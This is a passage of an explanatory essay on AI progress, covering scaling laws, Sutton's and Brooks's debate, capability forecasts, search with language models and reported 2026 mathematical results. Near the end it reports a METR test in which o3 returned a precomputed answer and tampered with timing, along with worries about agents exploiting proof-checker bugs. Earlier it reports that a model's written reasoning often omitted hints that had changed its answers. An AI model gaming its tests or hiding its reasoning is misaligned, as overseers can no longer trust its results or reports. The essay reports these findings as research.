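Chinchilla did better than the larger model on most tests, as the formula suggested, and took less computation to run because it was a quarter of the size. The result made good text look as scarce as computing power. However, nobody had to write that text specifically to train a model, whereas Lenat's team had to write Cyc's axioms.

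Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict abilities. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

By 2026 the amount of computation used in training was also a poor guide to ability. Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, returned to the subject that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, adds that he still considered computing power perhaps the most important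 resource for AI research. Companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model-building methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and the newer methods by a factor of 3.7.

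Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and the balance between computation and ideas may be different at the frontier. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run 4 times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, small experiments underestimate how much they help, and it makes little sense to ask how much of a model's ability came from computation and how much from ideas.

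### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that the same pattern had recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use more computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if the computing power available to them would stay constant, when its price was falling exponentially.

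Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He agreed with the founders of AI that general methods such as search matter most, but disagreed with their plan to make search manageable by writing down what experts know. He thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, so programmers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover them for itself.

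Sutton's history is slightly oversimplified. He attributed Deep Blue's victory to massive search, but it also relied on extensive hand-written chess knowledge. Wang's logic program is a better counterexample, because it beat the Logic Theorist mostly by using a better representation. Sutton could reply that propositional logic is unusually simple and that nobody has found such a shortcut for vision. Cyc and the early vision programs fit his account well.

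Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successes of learning depended on human design that Sutton had ignored. For instance, people had designed image-recognition networks to account for the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and making a network learn this from examples would waste a great deal of computation. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarizes Brooks's view as being that nobody had ever seen pure search and learning succeed. Brooks also objected that chips were improving more slowly than before, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20.

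In 2020 researchers at Google in effect tested Brooks's first objection. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and has far less built-in knowledge of images than AlexNet. It did slightly worse than networks of AlexNet's type when trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. Brooks was right that built-in knowledge saves data and computation, but its advantage can disappear when both are plentiful, as Sutton argued.

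Computation kept growing even as chip improvement slowed, because companies bought far more chips. Brooks's point about power consumption has held up better, particularly for small robots, which must carry their own batteries. People still choose the architecture, the training text and the rewards, but these choices apply to many tasks at once, whereas a DENDRAL rule applied to one family of molecules.

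### The order in which abilities arrived

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is so recent that people are not very good at it, which makes it seem harder than it is.

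In his 1983 history of the field, Newell had described a similar belief, which he called a "myth", that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate while abilities people share with other animals, such as recognition, were very hard. Some evidence supports this belief. SAINT passed a calculus examination in 1961, half a century before the image classifier AlexNet, and when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, a member of DeepMind's team had to place the stones for it.

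Learned models changed the order in which abilities arrived. Computers came close to human level at recognizing photographs in 2015, before any could hold a sensible conversation on an open subject. Fluent writing followed around 2020, useful suggestions for computer code in 2021, and convincing pictures from written descriptions in 2022. For a while, models reversed the old pattern, writing passable poems but failing at long addition. Reasoning models then brought rapid gains in mathematics and programming from late 2024. Robots improved too, but in 2023, when language models were passing law examinations, no robot could be trusted to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

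Evolution does not explain this order well, because seeing and grasping are both ancient abilities, but only seeing came early in AI. The supply of training data explains more. The internet holds billions of pictures and an enormous amount of text, but very few recordings of the forces and movements involved in folding a shirt. Programming and mathematics have a further advantage because a computer can often check an answer and use the result as a reward in training.

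This account suggests that robots should improve when they are also trained on other kinds of data, and some evidence supports this. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a robot-control model called RT-2 on text and pictures from the web as well as recordings of robots. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for its predecessor. But web data about what cups are for helps a robot choose the right object more than it helps the robot hold it.

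### Forecasting from training computation

Moravec had asked how much computation it would take to run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that training as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

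One of her estimates was based on childhood and education. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, it performs 10^24 in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her highest estimate, about 10^41 operations, was based on evolution and counted the nervous systems of all our ancestors. The others lay in between, and most assumed a network that was about as powerful as a brain but learned much less efficiently than a person. Weighing them all, she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date up to about 2040.

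The highest of these figures is 10^17 times the lowest, so the date depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each. Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use their operations so differently that comparing them this way could not produce a date, and he cited Moravec's forecast as an earlier failure. But Cotra's assumptions were explicit, so researchers could correct them using later evidence. The models Kaplan described used at most 100 times the computation of her childhood estimate, which puts them near the bottom of her range. Better algorithms explain part of that gap, since her figures assumed the algorithms of 2020.

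Other forecasters surveyed experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate between 2040 and 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2075 for a 90% chance. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a large survey in 2022 gave 2060, and a similar one in 2023 gave 2047. This 13-year shift suggests that the answers depended a good deal on recent news, which included ChatGPT.

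The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. The same 2023 survey gave 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Yet machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, since occupations are made up of tasks.

Researchers' forecasts of particular abilities could be just as far off. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, less than two years later. He also checked a range of forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly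 all of them, including his own, had predicted slower progress than occurred. The main exceptions were forecasts by the leaders of AI companies, which were somewhat too optimistic. The best-known researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, had expected far too much.

### Forecasting from the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, developed a measure that does not rely on opinion or biology. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. These figures come from the newsletter Understanding AI and from Cotra, who now works at METR:

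| Model | Released | Task length for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that models could do doubled about every seven months. Going from five-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, or about a year of full-time work, takes between eight and nine doublings. That is five years at seven months per doubling, but just under three at four months.

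In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that this already looked much too low, because Opus 4.6 was halfway there. She did not take the exact figure for Opus 4.6 literally, since the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The measurements had become imprecise because few tasks were long enough to challenge the best models, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

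The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on this trend. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. He did so because he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and reduced the task length he thought such a system would need.

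Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

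The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In Lifland and colleagues' own model, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

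This forecast is only as reliable as the one estimate that changed it so much, and outsiders cannot check that estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR attributed too much of the speed-up to AI. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress is 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. The rate of progress doubles only if the computation available for experiments also doubles. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up.

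Tests may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated task lengths with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length of tasks that models can complete at work doubled every four months, it would be only 20 months behind the extrapolation. But Naam also found that the gap was growing, which is harder to reconcile with a forecast of 2027.

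### Whether scaling learned models is enough

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. One common reason was that the supply of new text was running out. OpenAI's figures suggest that progress from training on text had slowed. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

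The slowdown then ended. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, but Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. The figures are evidence that pretraining had not reached a limit. Because neither company has explained in detail what it changed, they are not evidence that greater size alone caused the faster progress.

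Models that predict text better are also not always more capable. In the comparison that 机器之心 reproduces from Kaplan's article, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on Anthropic's index of general capability (149 against 137). The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. So the sceptics were right if "current approaches" meant only larger models and more text, but by 2026 no leading laboratory relied on those alone.

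In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that language models imitate what people write, whereas an intelligent agent should learn from the consequences of its own actions. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly addresses this objection, because the model learns from its own attempts. The mathematical results these models produced in 2026 also make it hard to argue that they can only repeat what people already know. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

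The evidence is weaker for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and defining one for choosing a good research direction is as hard as it was to define a test for Simon's sick-leave policy.

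Unlike the early search programs, learned models can pick up some judgement from examples without an exact test. They are getting better at tasks that need such judgement. METR rated the best models' test designs "clearly below the bar" in 2025 and those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" a year later.

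## Search guided by learned models, 2022 to 2026

Language models get most of their ability from training, but from 2022 researchers also had them search while working on a problem. The founders of AI had to specify by hand which candidates were worth trying, whereas a language model learns this from data. By November 2026 a mathematician working with such a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. It is less clear how much of this progress came from search, partly because the most capable models search without a separate search program.

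### Sampling many answers

The simplest way to use test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, is to generate many answers and pick one. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022), a language model trained to write programs for coding contests, wrote up to a million programs for each problem. It ran them on the few worked examples in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. It then ran the rest on new inputs, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted at most ten from the largest groups. In simulated contests, it ranked near the middle of the human entrants.

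If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.996% for 1,000. But the solver must also identify the right answer, and most questions have no examples to test it on. A common substitute is to choose the most frequent answer. This fails if a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and taking more samples makes the wrong choice more likely.

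### Tree search over steps

A model that samples whole answers may make an early mistake that wastes the rest of the attempt. Tree search evaluates steps along the way. In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 on the game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program then asked GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, kept the five most promising partial solutions and asked for further steps. In this example, the next step could be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

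In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning once, 49% when it had 100 attempts and 74% with tree search. In the tree search, GPT-4 both proposed the moves and served as the evaluation function, without any training for the game. However, a simple program can solve these puzzles without a language model, because there are only 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps and it can try them all in an instant.

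### Evolutionary search over programs

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2023, searches for a program that constructs the answer to a problem. They tried it on a problem that generalises the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can be laid out without containing a set. With eight features there would be 3^8 = 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the maximum.

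There are about 10^1,975 collections of such cards. FunSearch looked instead for a short program that gives each card a priority. A fixed program then took cards in order of priority, skipped any that would complete a set, and counted the rest. In each round, a language model was given some of the best priority programs so far and wrote a new one, which the system scored and kept if it did well. After roughly a million programs, FunSearch had found 512 cards without a set, compared with the previous record of 496.

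Friedberg had also tried to improve programs by trial and error in the 1950s, but his system did worse than chance. FunSearch had two advantages over his. Most changes a language model makes to a program are at least sensible, and the score rewarded partial success, so a set of 500 cards scored higher than one of 490.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can revise much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires. Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. He also found, without knowing why,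 that the system worked better when the instructions included encouragement such as "You can do this".

### Proof search with a checker

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof consists mostly of tactics, commands that replace a goal with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The induction tactic replaces this with two goals: that 0² + 0 is even, and that if n² + n is even, then so is (n + 1)² + (n + 1). The first is arithmetic. The second holds because (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is larger than n² + n by 2(n + 1), which is even.

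The Logic Theorist also worked backwards from the goal, but it had only a few methods to choose from. A tactic in Lean can use any theorem in a large library or introduce a new expression, so the number of possible moves is unlimited. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof handles this the way the game program AlphaZero does. A network generates possible tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take, and a tree search explores those tactics. If a tactic produces several goals, the program has to prove them all, so it rates the tactic by the hardest one.

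AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million statements, which another model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical problems. Some of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion program solved a fourth, which gave them a silver-medal score. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof made up variations and trained on them before returning to the originals.

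The same combination has since solved research problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Long chains of reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics team, and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 o1 answers to each problem raised its score to 83%.

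OpenAI published few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program checks the final results. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a right answer scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

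This training raised the score of an early version of the model from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same examination. Its answers got longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, though nobody had taught it how to check its work. This meets the stricter definition of search, because the model generates alternatives and rejects some. It also resembles how de Groot's chess players followed one line at a time.

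The written reasoning looks like the think-aloud records that Newell and Simon collected, but it doesn't fully show how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of those cases.

DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, but it did not work well enough to use. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, whereas DeepSeek's model chooses from about 129,000 tokens at every step. There are therefore about 10^15 possible sequences of ten chess moves, and about 10^51 of ten tokens. Most of those token sequences are nonsense that the model would never generate, but the number of sensible ones is still enormous. When DeepSeek limited how far each branch could grow, the search tended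 to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

The search also needed a second network to score unfinished reasoning, and that network proved hard to train. In Go, the result of a game is clear evidence about the positions that led to it. A wrong final answer is weaker evidence about the steps before it, because a sound argument can go wrong in the last line. DeepSeek found that tree search could help a finished model if a good scoring network was available. It could not reproduce the loop that had worked in Go, in which search keeps improving the network, but did not conclude that this was impossible. Later in 2025, *DeepSearch* reported a small-scale success using tree search during the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model averaged 62.95% on a group of mathematics tests, a record for its size, with 5.7 times less computing time.

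Models that reasoned in long chains soon did better than AlphaProof. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit and did not use Lean.

### Whether training adds abilities

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may teach a model new ways to reason, or it may only make the model more likely to use ways it already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts.

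Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 5%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 7.5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained one solves only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was all present in the original models, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. Similarly, self-play mostly taught Miłosz and colleagues' chess network to pick winning moves it had already ranked second or third.

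With more attempts, a model is also more likely to be right by luck. The answers on the American examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random has a 23% chance of getting a question right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in some of the successful answers, but nobody can read all of them.

Later experiments suggest that the result depends on how the model is trained. In May 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed no matter how many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new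 reasoning reliable. Models from three families improved both when given one attempt and when given 256. The new reasoning came partly from the teacher, so the improvement is not evidence that a model would have found it alone.

The distinction matters less for long problems than it seems to. If a model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is about 10^−46. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 37%. The first model could already produce the proof, but only by an extremely unlikely chance, as Ashby's cubic centimetre of air could produce an equation.

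### Search inside networks

A network that chooses a move in a single pass could still represent future moves internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested for this in a network from Leela Chess Zero, using puzzles whose first move makes sense only because of a later one. A simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. The network also used this information to choose its first move. When the researchers disrupted the values for the square where the later move would land, the network got much worse at choosing the first move, while disrupting most other squares had little effect.

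Following one line of moves to its end is look-ahead, but search in the stricter sense also requires considering alternatives. In 2025 Diogo Cruz found evidence that the same network considers alternatives, and that in some positions it processes information about moves up to seven turns ahead. How much it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play it by trial and error, without a programmed model of the game. They could read from its internal values a plan for which way to push a box from each square. The plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered these values to encode a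 different plan, the network usually carried it out. The network also solved more levels when it had extra processing steps before its first move.

Anthropic researchers found a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same year. They asked it to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its internal values represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and it wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit".

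These networks all learned to plan because planning helped with their training task, without a programmer specifying the method. But the experiments cover only short plans in narrow tasks, and researchers do not know how much of a large model's ability depends on this kind of planning.

### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of guided search because they have no known answer for a model to memorize. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that one of its models had found arrangements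 with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. With 10^100 points, that gives about 25 times as many pairs as points, and the ratio grows without limit as n increases.

The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not set it up to search through proof strategies. Erdős's grid is based on numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a subject that few people had connected with the problem. This fits McCarthy's definition of a creative solution, which uses concepts found neither in the problem nor in the general knowledge around it.

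In July the model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that a map made of polynomials can be reversed as a whole if it can be reversed within a small enough region around every point. The counterexample takes three numbers and returns three. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed as a whole, because that output doesn't determine which of the three inputs it came from. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

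The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is very easy to check but very hard to find by trying possibilities. It is a map made of three polynomials, each with up to 120 coefficients. Restricting every coefficient to whole numbers from −12 to 12 would still leave about 10^503 candidates. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) calculated that about 1,300 quantities must all be zero for a map of this kind to work, and judged it highly unlikely that brute force would find one.

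Terence Tao also explained why the example is less surprising than it looks. A cubic such as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which factor is chosen as the linear one. A map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore sends three different inputs to the same output, and the counterexample is a disguised version of such a map. As with the colours of the mutilated checkerboard, a change of representation removes most of the search. But people worked out this explanation afterwards, so it does not show how the model found the example.

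OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems in *On mass-produced math*. The model had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them.

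Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is very little for a search. Even 20 million tokens would cover only 2,000 ideas if each idea took 10,000 tokens, whereas Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions in a second. A person could consider 2,000 ideas in under three and a half hours at Simon and Newell's rate of ten states a minute. The founders of AI expected good heuristics to make hard problems solvable with few candidates, and these results are the best evidence so far that they were right. However, the models learned their heuristics in training, and nobody has written them down.

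The Riemann hypothesis states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly ½. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but that during the attempt it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

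OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had since worked through the proof. If no zero has a real part above θ, the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^θ. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and a limit of 7/8 allows the estimate to be off by about 10^21. The Riemann hypothesis, which puts the limit at 1/2, would reduce this error to about 10^12.

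On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checking that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

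Alpöge guided Claude for months. A reporter cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's single prompts. Alpöge chose the general approach, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude supplied much of the technical argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the October results of what a model can do alone, but it shows the value of a checker that gives partial credit, as the clicks of Simon's defective safe do. The proof has 175,187 separate modules, and if one fails in Lean, its author can repair it and keep the rest.

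### ARC-AGI and Chollet's case for program search

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet argues that solving such a puzzle means putting together a small new program. Neural networks are good at quick, approximate judgements but unreliable at exact steps. Program search is exact but runs into the combinatorial explosion, so he wants a network to guide it.

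In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle in a public set from the ARC-AGI benchmark, and kept those that gave the right result on the example pairs. This solved 50% of the puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly solved well under 10%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI with a very large amount of test-time compute. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, guessed that o3 was searching through chains of reasoning much as AlphaZero searches through moves, but OpenAI staff described it as a single model trained with more reinforcement learning.

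Newer versions of the test have not lasted long:

| Test | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | best models: under 1% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2: 79%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can still make a large difference. Chollet was right that direct answers from a language model would not be enough, since scores rose only when models used more computation on each puzzle. But the best results came from general reasoning models rather than a separate program search. These models can write and test programs as part of their reasoning, and the scores do not measure how often they do.

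### Searching without a reliable test

The rarer the right candidates are, the more reliable the test has to be. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is right, and a test passes every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones pass, so only about 9% of those that pass are right. If the test instead passes only one in a million wrong candidates, nearly all of those that pass are right.

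A model trained or selected by its score may also learn to exploit the test. In 2025 METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Proof checkers have bugs too, and Joachim Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models got very good at finding them that year, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do so without being asked, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof.

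Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is an experiment in which AI agents did research on AI and wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

The Riemann proof shows a similar gap within mathematics. Lean can verify that the proof is correct but not whether it explains anything, and according to Torres the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Wang had the same difficulty with the theorems his program generated in 1958.

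Other evidence suggests that the gap is narrower than Kapoor and colleagues suggest. The gold-medal Olympiad proofs and the unit distance proof were written in ordinary mathematical prose, which no simple program can check. Mathematicians also praised the ideas in the unit distance proof, and OpenAI quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as calling such models capable of "original ingenious ideas". Training no longer needs an exact test either. In 2025 researchers at Scale AI had a language model grade answers to medical questions against a checklist, used the grades as rewards, and got better answers. METR's rising ratings for the tests that models design also suggest a narrower gap, though the gap could widen even while models improve on both sides of it.

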